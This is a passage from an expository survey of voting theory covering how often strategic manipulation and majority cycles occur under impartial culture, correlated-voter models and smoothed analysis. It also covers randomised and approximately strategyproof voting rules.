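Under plurality, the share of manipulable profiles is of order 1/√n, as Mossel and Rácz state in their list of open problems. For three candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, a short calculation gives the constant. A supporter of the third-placed candidate can change the winner only if the two leaders are tied, or if the one who would win a tie is a single vote behind. The gap between any two candidates has a standard deviation of √(2n/3), so it takes each particular value near zero with probability of about 0.49/√n. There are two suitable values and three possible pairs of leaders, and when two candidates are level, the third is behind them half the time. Altogether that makes about 1.5/√n:

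| Voters | Profiles where some voter can manipulate plurality |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% |

On a manipulable profile with 100 voters, the only voters who can gain individually are the 15 or so who support the third candidate and prefer the runner-up to the winner. A random new ballot puts the runner-up first one time in three. So for a random voter on a random profile, a random misreport succeeds about once in 140 attempts. The theorems' bounds are consistent with a search that takes billions of years, but this one would finish almost immediately.

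For a fixed number of candidates k, the rate also falls at least as fast as 1/√n under the Borda count. One ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most 2(k − 1) points, while the gap typically grows in proportion to √n. The same reasoning covers Copeland's method and the single transferable vote, because both decide the winner by comparing vote totals, and one ballot changes a total only slightly.

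This protection comes from spreading power over many voters. If three voters decide everything by plurality among themselves, with ties broken in a fixed order, exactly one profile in six is manipulable, however many other voters there are. Mossel and Rácz ask whether every rule that treats voters alike must, like plurality, leave at least order √n voters able to manipulate on an average profile. They leave the question open, but a proof would give a far more useful bound than the existing ones.

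All these rates are for voters who act alone. With 10,000 voters and three candidates, the plurality winner leads by about 49 votes on average, while about 1,600 supporters of the third candidate prefer the runner-up. If these supporters coordinate, they can change the result in nearly every election.

Without coordination, the same tactic can backfire. Faliszewski and Procaccia give an example with the Borda count, where a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Of 209 voters, 104 rank L, B, U, 98 rank B, L, U, and seven rank U, B, L. If everyone votes honestly, B beats L by 307 points to 306. One supporter of L can create a tie by moving B to last place. But if every supporter of L and every supporter of B moves the rival to last place, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

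## How the distribution of votes changes the answer

Most of the failure rates so far assume impartial culture, where voters pick their rankings independently and uniformly at random. Real voters know something about the candidates and listen to one another, so their rankings are unlikely to fit this assumption. The distribution of votes affects how often a rule fails far more for some conditions than for others.

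### Why impartial culture is contested

In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) notes that impartial culture has drawn much criticism, but that no other probability model has won wide acceptance.

The main problem is that impartial culture makes every pair of candidates tie on average. With 10,000 voters, the share who prefer a to b is usually within a percentage point of 50%, so chance alone decides all three contests. Suppose instead that each voter, still acting independently, has a 52% chance of preferring a to b, b to c, and a to c. A cycle then occurs in fewer than one election in 30,000, because chance must reverse at least one of these majorities.

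This doesn't contradict the quantitative Arrow theorem. Koehler and Mossel point out that an earlier proof extends the theorem to voters who draw their rankings independently from any single distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. But the theorem then measures the distance between rules under that distribution. In the 52% example, majority voting returns a, b, c in nearly every election, so it is close to a constant rule, which the theorem exempts.

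The observed frequency of cycles varies with the kind of election. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, collected studies of 265 elections and found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. Researchers may have picked some of those elections because they suspected a cycle. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked-Choice Voting in the United States*, found only one cycle in more than 180 American elections, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Myers (2024), in *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections*, studied over 10,000 online polls. About 17% of polls with at least ten voters had no option that beat all the others, compared with about 2% of polls with at least 100 voters. Some of this difference may come from ties, which are more common in small polls. Under impartial culture, however, cycles become more common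 as the electorate grows.

### When everyone influences everyone

A population with a known favourite is an easy case. Koehler and Mossel study a harder one, in which no candidate has an advantage beforehand but voters tend to agree.

Define the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs of candidates they order differently, and let D be the total distance over all pairs of voters. The probability of a profile is proportional to

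exp(−2βD/n),

where β sets the strength of the tendency to agree. At β = 0 this is impartial culture. As β grows, profiles with less disagreement become more likely. One can also picture voters who take turns, in random order, to reconsider their rankings, each leaning slightly towards the current average opinion. For every β, a single voter is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three candidates.

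For β below 3/4, the probability that majority voting produces no cycle tends to

(3/(2π))·arccos(3/(4β − 9))

as the number of voters grows. This generalises Guilbaud's formula:

| β | 3/(4β − 9) | Angle | No cycle | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/3 | 109.5° | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | −3/7 | 115.4° | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.75 (limit) | −1/2 | 120° | 100% | 0% |

The reason lies in the three scaled vote totals from Guilbaud's calculation, one for each of the questions "a over b?", "b over c?" and "c over a?". A cycle occurs only when all three totals have the same sign. In a large electorate, their variance is 1/(3 − β) in the direction where all three rise together and 1/(3/4 − β) in the directions where some rise and others fall. The second variance is four times the first at β = 0 and ten times at β = 0.5. As β approaches 3/4, the second variance grows without limit, so the totals almost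 always have mixed signs.

At β = 0.5, cycles are less than half as common as under impartial culture, even though voters barely agree more often than they would by chance. The correlation between two voters' answers to the same question is about 1.8/n, so in an electorate of 1,000, any two voters agree on a given pair of alternatives about 50.1% of the time.

### The transition at β = 3/4

When β is above 3/4, voters' preferences concentrate around one of the six possible rankings, all equally likely, and every pairwise contest is won by a margin proportional to n. Solving Koehler and Mossel's equations for β = 1 shows that about 76% of voters agree with society's ranking on each neighbouring pair, and about 92% prefer society's first choice to its last. The probability of a majority cycle is exponentially small in n.

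Majority voting is a genuine way around Arrow's theorem here. At β = 1, any given voter's ranking matches society's only about 54% of the time, so majority voting is far from a dictatorship. It isn't close to a constant rule either, because all six outcomes are equally likely, whereas in the 52% example the winner was predictable before anyone voted.

Koehler and Mossel prove that the quantitative Arrow theorem still holds when β is below 3/4. The guaranteed cycle rate δ now depends on β as well as ε, but still not on n. Their proof compares the model with impartial culture, in which voters are independent. The ratio of a profile's probabilities under the two models depends only on the three scaled vote totals, which are rarely large when β is below 3/4. An event whose probability stays above a constant under one model therefore stays above a constant, possibly a smaller one, under the other.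 So a rule that is far from the exact solutions when voters influence one another is also far from them when voters are independent. By Mossel's theorem, such a rule produces cycles with probability above a constant when voters are independent, and by the same comparison it also does so when they influence one another.

Therefore, no rule outside the exceptions can make cycles vanish below the threshold, but ordinary majority voting makes them vanish above it. The constant δ must shrink to zero as β approaches 3/4 because the probability of a majority cycle also shrinks to zero.

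With k candidates, the proof works for β below 1/(k − 1), and Koehler and Mossel show that the model behaves differently when β is above 3/(k + 1). They conjecture that the change happens at exactly 3/(k + 1), as it does for k = 3. With ten candidates, the two values are 0.11 and 0.27, and the model's behaviour between them is unproved.

### When voters are correlated only in pairs

In Koehler and Mossel's second model, voters come in couples. Partners tend to agree with each other, but different couples are independent.

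As β increases from zero, the probability of a majority cycle falls from 8.8% to a minimum of about 7.1% at β ≈ 0.503, where partners agree on about 77% of pairwise comparisons. It then rises back toward 8.8% as β grows without limit. In that limit, partners always submit the same ranking, so each couple acts as one voter in an impartial-culture election with half as many voters.

The quantitative Arrow theorem holds for every β in this model. Comparison with impartial culture does not prove this, because a rule that counts how many couples agree can give different results under the two models. Koehler and Mossel instead redo Mossel's proof with each couple as a unit, which requires new estimates because partners' votes are correlated.

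Strong agreement within couples thus does far less to prevent cycles than barely detectable agreement across the whole electorate. Koehler and Mossel's two models are the most connected network and one where each voter has a single link. They suggest that tight communities with few links between them may behave like the couples, so more agreement inside each community could eventually make cycles more common. They also conjecture that the quantitative Arrow theorem holds on any social network where influence is weak enough.

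### Adversarial votes with random noise

All these results depend on a particular model of the electorate. Smoothed analysis requires weaker assumptions. An adversary chooses the voters' underlying preferences, each ballot then departs from them at random, and a good rule has to work whatever the adversary chooses. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented the method to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve optimisation problems, is fast in practice even though some contrived inputs make it very slow.

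In Xia's version, the adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution from some allowed set, and the voters draw their rankings independently. Every allowed distribution must give each ranking at least some fixed positive probability.

Xia proved that majority cycles then either disappear exponentially fast as n grows or don't disappear at all. Which happens depends on whether any weighted average of the allowed distributions has a cycle in its pairwise majorities, with ties allowed to count in either direction. If none does, cycles are exponentially rare. If one does, the adversary can keep their probability above a constant for infinitely many electorate sizes. Impartial culture falls in the second group because all its pairwise contests are ties.

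An example without ties splits the electorate equally among Condorcet's three rankings and adds noise from the Mallows model, which gives each ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, where d is its distance from the voter's original ranking. With φ = 1/2, each voter swaps any two neighbouring candidates a third of the time. The original two-thirds majorities shrink to 52.4%, but they still form a cycle. With 10,000 voters, fewer than one election in a million would have no cycle.

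Xia found a different pattern for the conflict between anonymity (treating all voters alike), neutrality (treating all alternatives alike) and resolvability (always returning a single winner).

Two voters with opposite preferences between two alternatives are enough to show the conflict, since only a name could break the tie. In general, the conflict arises at profiles where, for each alternative, some relabelling moves it but leaves the profile unchanged. Different alternatives may need different relabellings.

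Such profiles must satisfy several equations at once. Xia's main lemma shows that the random vote counts satisfy r independent equations with probability of order n^(−r/2) if the adversary can put the expected counts on the solution set. With four alternatives, swapping a with b and c with d matches the 24 rankings into 12 pairs. The swap leaves the vote counts unchanged only if both rankings in each pair have equally many supporters. This gives 12 equations, so under impartial culture the conflict occurs with probability of order n^(−6).

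Ordinary tie-breaking does much worse. A scoring rule that breaks ties by a fixed order of the alternatives or by one fixed voter's ranking violates anonymity or neutrality with probability of order n^(−1/2). Xia instead breaks ties with the most popular ranking whose number of supporters no other ranking shares. For an even number of alternatives, this achieves the best possible rate whenever the uniform distribution is among the averages.

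### Regions and boundaries

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) gives a geometric criterion for when adding noise to the votes makes a rule unlikely to break a condition. It describes a profile by the share of voters who hold each ranking. With three candidates, there are six shares that add up to 1, so each profile is a point in a five-dimensional space. The criterion depends on the shape of the set of profiles where the rule breaks the condition.

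In their model, an adversary picks a starting profile and noise changes each ranking independently. The noise level φ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which produces impartial culture. A condition is smoothed-satisfied if, for any fixed positive φ, the probability of a violation tends to zero as n grows, for every starting profile and every noise level from φ to 1. It is smoothed-violated if the adversary can find a profile where the violation remains after weak noise with probability tending to 1.

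**Solid regions.** Consider a plurality election with these votes:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c |
| 35% | b, a, c |
| 25% | c, b, a |

Plurality elects a, although b beats a by 60% to 40% and c by 75% to 25%. This violates the Condorcet criterion, which requires a rule to elect any candidate who wins every pairwise contest.

The election also violates IIA. Flanigan and colleagues use a version for rules that pick a single winner, which says that if a wins, b cannot win after voters change their rankings unless some voter changes her order of a and b. Here b wins if the last group moves c below b, although no voter has changed her order of a and b.

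Both violations persist if fewer than 2.5% of voters change their rankings, whatever the changes: a still wins, b still beats both rivals, and b would still win if c's supporters moved c down. Random noise that changes 1% of 10,000 rankings on average will almost certainly stay within that limit, and this is even more certain with a larger electorate.

Suppose every profile within distance r of the starting profile is a violation, where distance is the sum of the differences between the shares. Flanigan and colleagues show that under weak enough noise the violation remains with probability at least 1 − exp(−r²n/2). The proof uses only the fact that, when noise acts on each voter independently, the proportion of changed rankings stays close to its average.

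Almost every standard voting rule divides the space of profiles with a finite number of flat surfaces, and the result can change only at one of these surfaces. Under plurality, for example, one surface contains the profiles where a and b have the same number of first-place votes.

A group of g voters can move a profile by a distance of at most 2g/n, so it can change the winner only if the profile is within that distance of a surface. Noise scatters the profile over a distance of order 1/√n, which is much larger than 2g/n when g is much smaller than √n. Even if the adversary places the initial profile exactly on a surface, the probability that the noisy profile is close enough for the group to change the winner is of order g/√n.

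A group of that size usually can't change the result at all, whether its members lie, stay at home or vote honestly, so Flanigan and colleagues can establish several conditions with one argument. They compared the scoring rules with Copeland's method, minimax and Kemeny–Young. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, and Kemeny–Young elects the top candidate in the ranking that disagrees least with the voters.

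| Condition | What it requires | Where these rules break it |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | b can't overtake the winner a unless someone reorders a and b | a solid region, for every rule |
| Condorcet criterion | a candidate who wins every pairwise contest is elected | a solid region, for the scoring rules |
| Majority criterion | a candidate whom most voters rank first is elected | a solid region, for scoring rules other than plurality |
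| Consistency | if every district elects the same candidate, so does the whole electorate | a solid region, for minimax, Kemeny–Young and Copeland |
| Group strategyproofness | no small group gains by misreporting | near a surface |
| Group participation | no small group gains by not voting | near a surface |
| Resolvability | there is a single winner | on a surface, except for Copeland |

Copeland's method is an exception because it counts only who wins each pairwise contest. If three candidates form a cycle with clear majorities, all three tie with one win and one loss each. Small changes to the votes don't break the tie, so the tied profiles fill a solid region.

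### How slowly the boundary violations disappear

For rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, the rate of order g/√n is the best possible. Xia (2021), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, considered four conditions that conflict with the criterion:

- strategyproofness
- participation, under which nobody gains by staying at home
- half-way monotonicity, under which nobody gains by reversing her ranking
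- Maskin monotonicity, under which the winner still wins if voters move it up relative to the others

The first and last conditions conflict with the Condorcet criterion when there are at least three alternatives, and Xia's results for the other two require at least four. When any one of the four conditions is extended to groups of up to g voters, where g is at most √n, every rule in a large electorate breaks either that condition or the Condorcet criterion with probability at least of order g/√n. This holds under both impartial culture and Xia's broader models. Several familiar rules, including Copeland's method and minimax, achieve this rate for strategyproofness.

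For participation, Xia starts from a known proof that no rule can satisfy both conditions. The proof builds a branching sequence of elections by adding or removing a few ballots at each step. Every rule eventually breaks one of the conditions, whichever candidates it elects along the way. Xia places scaled copies of this sequence throughout the space of profiles, shows that they lead to many different violations, and calculates the chance that a random profile is among them.

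When violations occur at a rate of order 1/√n, their expected cost can still grow with the electorate, even though they become rarer. Xia imagines that each violation leads to a new vote at a cost proportional to n, which makes the expected cost of order √n. The constant in the bound may also be exponentially small in the number of alternatives, which leaves its value for a particular election unclear.

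### Why noise "resolves" Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem formally fails under noise, even though the familiar rules break IIA on solid regions. Flanigan and colleagues define a rule that elects voter 1's favourite on every profile except one, so voter 1 is not strictly a dictator. Unanimity can fail only at the exceptional profile. IIA can fail only at profiles where, for some pair of candidates, every voter ranks the pair as in the exceptional profile. Noise makes all these failures exponentially unlikely.

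Flanigan and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the rule is effectively a dictatorship. They propose a stronger condition, local non-dictatorship, which requires that at a given profile each voter has some ranking she could submit whose first choice would not win. The rule violates this condition at almost every profile. They leave open whether any rule can satisfy local non-dictatorship together with IIA and unanimity under noise.

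As stated, the question has another trivial answer. A rule that always elects candidate a satisfies IIA and local non-dictatorship on every profile. It breaks unanimity only if all voters rank the same other candidate first, and noise makes that exponentially unlikely too. As in the quantitative Arrow theorem, unanimity does almost nothing to exclude constant rules once rare failures are allowed. A more useful version of the question would have to exclude rules close to constant as well as those close to dictatorships.

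Among rules that decide each pair separately and satisfy IIA exactly, only those close to the exact solutions can have a smoothed guarantee that the probability of a cycle approaches zero. Such a guarantee must hold at every noise level up to φ = 1, where votes follow impartial culture, and Mossel's theorem shows that no other rules of this kind can meet it at that level.

### How many voters the noise needs

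The positive results describe what happens as the number of voters, n, grows, and n may have to be enormous. In the general bounds of Flanigan and colleagues, the probability of a violation is at most of order 1/(√n·p^(3/2)), where p is the smallest probability that noise gives to any ranking. If p is ten times smaller, keeping the same bound requires 1,000 times as many voters.

Realistic noise makes p tiny because a small shock may swap two similar candidates but will very rarely reverse a voter's whole ranking. Under the Mallows model with six candidates and φ = 0.2, the chance of a complete reversal is about one in 90 billion. Even if we ignore the other constants, the general bound would then require more than 10^32 voters.

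Better proofs give smaller bounds on the number of voters required for some rules. Flanigan and colleagues show that under plurality and the Borda count, ties and cases where a single voter can gain by lying become rare once n is large compared with a fixed power of k divided by φ. For strategyproofness, the power is k⁵ for plurality and k⁸ for Borda. No such bound is possible for veto, the rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last places, because the number of voters required grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

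Suppose that 10,000 voters all rank a and b in their top two places, while an eighth of them rank each of the other eight candidates last. With φ = 0.2, a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates one time in six, but the chance that she moves a or b to last place is only about 2.5 in a million. In at least 97% of elections, no voter does. The rule counts only last places, and the other candidates all have many, so a and b tie for the win. Any voter who prefers a to b can then make a the sole winner by ranking b last.

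To remove this problem, n must be at least of order 1/φ^(k−2), or about 390,000 in the example. If φ falls to 0.1, the required n grows 256-fold, whereas doubling the electorate is enough to preserve the bounds for plurality and Borda. Minimax also needs exponentially many voters, but with a smaller exponent. Under plurality, even swapping a voter's top two candidates changes the totals, so weak noise is enough to break up ties.

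### How these results fit the lower bounds

Flanigan and colleagues regard the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as resolved by noise, while the quantitative theorems show that manipulation can't be negligible. These results are compatible because they use different standards. A condition is smoothed-satisfied if the probability of a violation tends to zero at any speed, and that probability is non-negligible if it falls no faster than some inverse power of n. A probability that falls as 1/√n meets both standards. The two kinds of theorem could not conflict, because impartial culture is one of the distributions in the smoothed models. For rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, Xia's bound is far stronger than the one by Mossel and Rácz, which has n^67 in its denominator.

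The results for Arrow's theorem are consistent with this. Nisan's argument shows that a rule that always returns a ranking and is far from the exact solutions must violate IIA at a rate that doesn't shrink with n. The solid regions show the same thing for familiar single-winner rules.

The lower bounds for independent uniform voters (impartial culture) depend on close contests between every pair of candidates, so they do not carry over to every electorate. If voters are independent and one candidate is clearly ahead, the profile is usually far from a tie, and the probability that one voter can manipulate plurality falls exponentially with the number of voters. A smoothed guarantee must also cover electorates without such a lead, because the adversary can start with a tie.

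Smoothed analysis also makes a strong assumption, that noise affects each voter independently. The adversary can make the voters' underlying preferences as similar as it likes, but the model does not cover a news story that moves thousands of people in the same direction. Flanigan and colleagues expect this assumption to be hard to relax for general noise, and suggest starting with noise that rarely causes drastic changes of opinion.

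## Weaker forms of strategyproofness

The lower bounds on manipulation count the profiles where some voter could gain by lying. They don't measure the size of the gain, and they assume the voter knows every other ballot. A rule with many manipulable profiles might still be acceptable if the gains are tiny, or if voters know too little about the other ballots to find them.

Most attempts to use this make the outcome partly random. A randomised rule gives each alternative a probability of winning, and voters compare the resulting lotteries by expected utility. Strategyproofness then becomes a strong condition, because voting honestly must give a voter at least as much expected utility as lying, at every profile and for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

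### What chance alone can achieve

In 1977, Gibbard found all the rules that meet this condition. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, restate his theorem that every such rule picks at random among strategyproof rules of two kinds. A unilateral rule uses only one fixed voter's ballot, for instance by tossing a coin between her top two choices. A duple rule can elect only one of two fixed alternatives, for instance by majority vote. A rule is Pareto efficient if it never elects an alternative that every voter ranks below the same other alternative. The only rules that meet both conditions are random dictatorships, which draw a voter with fixed probabilities and elect her favourite.

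Random dictatorship can treat all voters alike and still give nobody a reason to lie, which no deterministic rule can do when three or more alternatives can win. But an alternative that 1% of voters rank first wins 1% of the time, and a compromise that everyone ranks second never wins.

Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asked how closely such rules can imitate familiar ones. He measured this by the lowest ratio, over all profiles, of the elected alternative's expected score to the highest score. To imitate a rule that awards points by position, one can draw a random voter and elect each alternative with probability proportional to the points she gives it. For plurality this is random dictatorship, and the lowest ratio is 2/(1 + √k), where k is the number of alternatives. With four alternatives, the worst case is a leader with half the votes and three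 rivals with a sixth each. The winner's expected share is then a third of the votes, which is two-thirds of the leader's share. With 100 alternatives, the lowest ratio is 18%.

| Rule to imitate | Ratio that some strategyproof rule guarantees | Upper limit for all strategyproof rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | of order 1/√k | of order 1/√k |
| Borda count | 1/2 plus a term of order 1/k | 1/2 plus a term of order 1/√k |
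| Copeland | 1/2 plus a term of order 1/k | 1/2 plus a term of order 1/k |
| Minimax | 0 | of order 1/k |

The limit for plurality follows from Gibbard's theorem. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 alternatives. In any mixture of unilateral and duple rules, the unilateral rules use the ballots of some ten voters at most a tenth of the time, and the duple rules rarely include some ten alternatives. Suppose those ten voters all support one suitably chosen alternative from those ten, while the other 90 voters each support a different one of the remaining 90. The leader then has ten votes and every other alternative has at most one, but the mixture elects the leader at most a fifth of the time.

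The figures for Borda look better than they are, because an alternative drawn at random already gets at least half of the highest score on average. With ten alternatives, drawing a random voter raises the guarantee only to 56%. You can't tell from a single ballot which of its top few alternatives is also near the top of everyone else's. Procaccia himself finds it hard to argue that his results get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

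Total utility is no easier to approximate. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen scale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1. They show that with three alternatives and many voters, the best guarantee of any strategyproof rule based on rankings is between 61.6% and 64.1% of the maximum total utility.

### Ignoring small gains

People may not bother to lie for a tiny benefit, since lying can be unpleasant and a profitable lie can be hard to find. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) therefore calls a rule ε-strategyproof if lying never raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, where utilities are between 0 and 1. Here ε is an amount of utility, not a distance between rules. This relaxation doesn't help deterministic rules, because if a lie replaces the winner with one that the voter prefers, some utilities that fit her ranking make the gain almost 1.

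For randomised rules it helps a great deal. Start with any deterministic rule f. For each alternative j, let d(j) be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for f to elect j, so that d is 0 for the actual winner. Birrell and Pass elect j with probability proportional to

max(1 − ξ·d(j), 0), where ξ = ε/(k(k + 1 + ε)).

Changing one ballot changes each d(j) by at most 1, and each of these weights by at most ξ. The weights add up to at least 1, because the winner's weight is 1. One ballot can therefore change each alternative's probability by at most ε/k, so a voter gains less than ε by lying. This is similar to differential privacy, where added noise hides the effect of any one person's data.

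An alternative can win only if d(j) is below 1/ξ, or roughly k(k + 1)/ε. With three alternatives and ε = 0.001, this limit is about 12,000 ballots. Each changed ballot can close the gap by two votes, so in a plurality election with 100 million voters, a lead of about 24,000 votes guarantees victory. Birrell and Pass give the necessary lead as 12,500, but that figure is the number of changed ballots.

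The method needs a large electorate. With 100 voters and ε = 0.1, an alternative that everyone ranks first would win only about 46% of the time. Guarding against collusion also makes the method less accurate, because the permitted distance has to grow by a factor of t² to limit the joint gain of t voters to ε. In the large election, protection against groups of ten would raise that distance from 12,000 ballots to 1.2 million.

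For a fixed number of alternatives, good rules therefore exist when ε is much larger than 1/n. A direct argument shows that plurality can't be approximated with ε much smaller than 1/n. Suppose a rule with three alternatives elects only alternatives that could win under plurality if fewer than 5% of ballots changed. Let b have 45% of first-place votes, c 35% and a 20%, and let all of c's supporters rank a second. The rule must elect b. Now let c's supporters switch to a one at a time. Once they have all switched, a leads b by 55% to 45%, so the rule must elect a.

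Throughout this process c has no chance of winning, so the probability of a rises from 0 to 1 in 0.35n steps, and at least one step raises it by about 2.9/n or more. The voter who takes that step loses nothing by abandoning c, so if she mainly wants to avoid b, she gains about 2.9/n by lying. At the same accuracy, Birrell and Pass's construction achieves ε of about 240/n, so 1/n is the right order for ε.

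Birrell and Pass make the more general claim that when ε is below 1/(nk³), only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules are ε-strategyproof. As stated, this is false. A counterexample is the rule that uses random dictatorship with probability 1 − ε and plurality with probability ε. No voter can gain more than ε by lying, however small ε is. The rule always elects a unanimous favourite, so if it were a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, every rule in the mixture would have to do the same. Among unilateral and duple rules, only dictatorships do, so the mixture would be a random dictatorship. But under a random dictatorship each supporter adds a fixed amount to an alternative's chances, and with three or more voters the plurality component makes this untrue.

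Their proof fails because Gibbard's theorem requires strategyproofness for all voters, including those who are almost indifferent between two alternatives. The proof adds a small chance of electing an alternative from a single voter's ballot, with higher places more likely. This is meant to make every lie lower the voter's expected utility by at least ε, so that the combined rule is exactly strategyproof and Gibbard's theorem applies. But the loss reaches ε only if the voter's utilities are evenly spaced. A voter who is almost indifferent between a and b loses almost nothing by swapping them. The counterexample is still very close to a random dictatorship, so a correct theorem would have to conclude that a rule is near the exact solutions, as the quantitative Arrow theorem does.

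Accuracy has to be measured in ballots, because no ε-strategyproof rule can reliably return f's winner. Suppose a rule returned f's winner with probability p on every profile. At a profile where a voter can manipulate f, lying would raise her chance of an outcome she likes at least as much as f's new winner from at most 1 − p to at least p, so her gain could be as large as 2p − 1. For ε = 0.05, any p above 52.5% is impossible unless f is a dictatorship or can elect only two alternatives. Birrell and Pass prove this with a threshold of 70% for three alternatives.

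### Lies that help under every utility function

Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, change which lies count as manipulation. Under weak strategyproofness, a lie counts only if it raises the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking. Equivalently, it must change the lottery without lowering, for any j, her chance of getting one of her top j alternatives. If a voter ranks a, b, c and her lie replaces an equal chance of all three with the certainty of b, it doesn't count, because it lowers her chance of getting a.

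Weak strategyproofness admits many more rules. One family elects each alternative with probability proportional to n^r, where n is the number of voters who rank it first. With r = 1 this is random dictatorship. If three alternatives have 40, 35 and 25 first places, the leader wins 79% of the time at r = 10 and 99.9% of the time at r = 50. Brandt and Lederer prove that all these rules are weakly strategyproof, so a weakly strategyproof rule can approximate plurality as closely as one likes. The same method works with Copeland scores in place of first-place counts.

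Their proof covers any rule that elects alternatives in proportion to suitable scores. A lie can't raise the score of the voter's favourite or lower the score of her last choice. If the lie increases the total score, her favourite's probability falls. If it decreases the total, her last choice becomes more likely. If the total stays the same, the lie lowers the score of the highest-ranked alternative whose score changes. In each case, the lie lowers her expected utility for some utility function.

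That utility function may be absurd. Take r = 50 and suppose that a and b have 38 first places each and c has 24. One of c's supporters, who ranks a second, could vote for a instead. This raises a's chance of winning from 50% to 79% and lowers c's chance by only about one in 20 billion. The lie is a mistake only if she cares about getting c instead of b nearly six billion times as much as about getting a instead of b. Weak strategyproofness therefore does little to remove the practical incentive to lie.

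Some weakly strategyproof rules are Pareto efficient, and others elect the candidate who wins every pairwise contest whenever one exists, whereas a strongly strategyproof rule can't guarantee that candidate a probability above 2/k. Brandt and Lederer show that weakly strategyproof rules can come arbitrarily close to satisfying both conditions, but they conjecture that none satisfies both exactly. They prove this for rules that pick the winner uniformly at random from some set of alternatives, when there are at least five alternatives and the number of voters is odd and at least five. If voters may rank alternatives as equal, a weakly strategyproof rule of this kind can be Pareto efficient only if it always chooses among the favourites of one or two fixed voters.

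### Voters who don't know the other ballots

In Bayesian versions of strategyproofness, a voter has a belief about the other ballots instead of knowing them. In the simplest case, she believes that the other ballots are independent and identically distributed, each drawn from the same distribution over rankings. A rule is strategyproof for a set of beliefs if, for every belief in the set and every utility function consistent with her ranking, voting honestly maximises her expected utility.

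*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) reports that Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen showed many deterministic rules to be strategyproof for voters with the uniform belief, known as impartial culture. Under plurality, a voter with this belief considers every pair of alternatives equally likely to tie for first place, so she should support her favourite. The result depends on this symmetry. If she instead expects a and b to get 34% of first places each and c 32%, then with 10,000 voters a tie for first place between a and b is more than a hundred times as likely as one that involves c, so a supporter of c usually does better by voting for a or b. Majumdar and Sen also found a large set of independent beliefs for which no reasonable deterministic rule is strategyproof.

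Andrew McLennan required strategyproofness for all independent and identically distributed beliefs. He showed that with at least three alternatives, random dictatorship is the only such rule that treats voters alike and is Pareto efficient. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) replaced Pareto efficiency with the much weaker condition that, for each alternative, there is at least one profile where everyone ranks it first and it wins with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that the rule's probabilities must still be within a constant times δ of random dictatorship on every profile. The constant doesn't depend on the number of voters, whereas simply adding error terms to McLennan's proof would give a bound that grows in proportion to that number.

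Uncertainty helps so little here because strategyproofness must hold for so many beliefs. If a rule treats voters alike, an alternative's expected probability of winning is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the belief, with coefficients that depend on the rule's output for each possible count of the ballots. When a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot, strategyproofness implies that the expected probabilities of all the other alternatives stay the same. If this is true for every belief, the polynomials before and after the swap must be identical, so the other alternatives' probabilities also stay the same on every profile, just as ordinary strategyproofness requires.

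*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* avoids this by allowing only coarse beliefs, whose probabilities are multiples of some step no smaller than α, such as 1%. A voter who thinks in whole percentages expects two alternatives either to have equal support or to differ by at least one percentage point. In an electorate of a million, one point is 10,000 votes, while random variation in the gap has a standard deviation of at most 1,000.

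Leung and colleagues use this in a rule that resembles repeated run-offs. If the leader is ahead of every other alternative by more than some margin, it wins. Otherwise, the rule eliminates every alternative that trails the leader by more than the margin and recounts the ballots among the rest. When it can't eliminate any more alternatives, plurality decides. With a margin of 5,000 votes in the example, the chance that a given comparison differs from what the voter expects is below one in a million, so her ballot almost never affects which alternatives survive. If she supports c but expects a and b to be tied far ahead, she can vote honestly, because her ballot will count for a or b once c is eliminated.

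A voter who expected a gap of exactly 0.5 percentage points would be at the margin, where one ballot is most likely to matter. Requiring coarse beliefs excludes such voters, whom McLennan's theorem includes. The number of voters must also exceed some polynomial in 1/α, so finer beliefs require larger electorates.

This leaves an exponentially small gain from lying. To remove it, Leung and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty as Birrell and Pass, with a tiny probability. They also assume that utilities are coarse, so no voter is nearly indifferent between two alternatives and the penalty lowers a liar's expected utility by at least a minimum amount. The resulting rule is exactly strategyproof for these voters but has an exponentially small chance of violating Pareto efficiency.

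Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish reverse the order of the assumptions in their condition, strategyproofness in the large. It fixes one belief that gives every type of report a positive probability, then lets the number of participants grow, and requires only that the gain from lying tends to zero. This can be a demanding condition in a market. For example, an auction where winners pay their own bids fails it, because bidding less than one's true value remains profitable however many bidders there are. The condition is very weak for voting. Under plurality, the chance that one ballot changes the winner tends to zero for every fixed belief of this kind, and so does the gain from lying.

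This is compatible with McLennan's theorem, which fixes the number of voters, considers every belief and allows no gain. According to Leung and colleagues, Gabriel Carroll proved an intermediate result, that a version of McLennan's impossibility still holds for deterministic rules if the permitted gain is much smaller than n^(−3/2). Plurality isn't a counterexample, because a voter who expects a and b to tie can gain an amount of order 1/√n by abandoning c.

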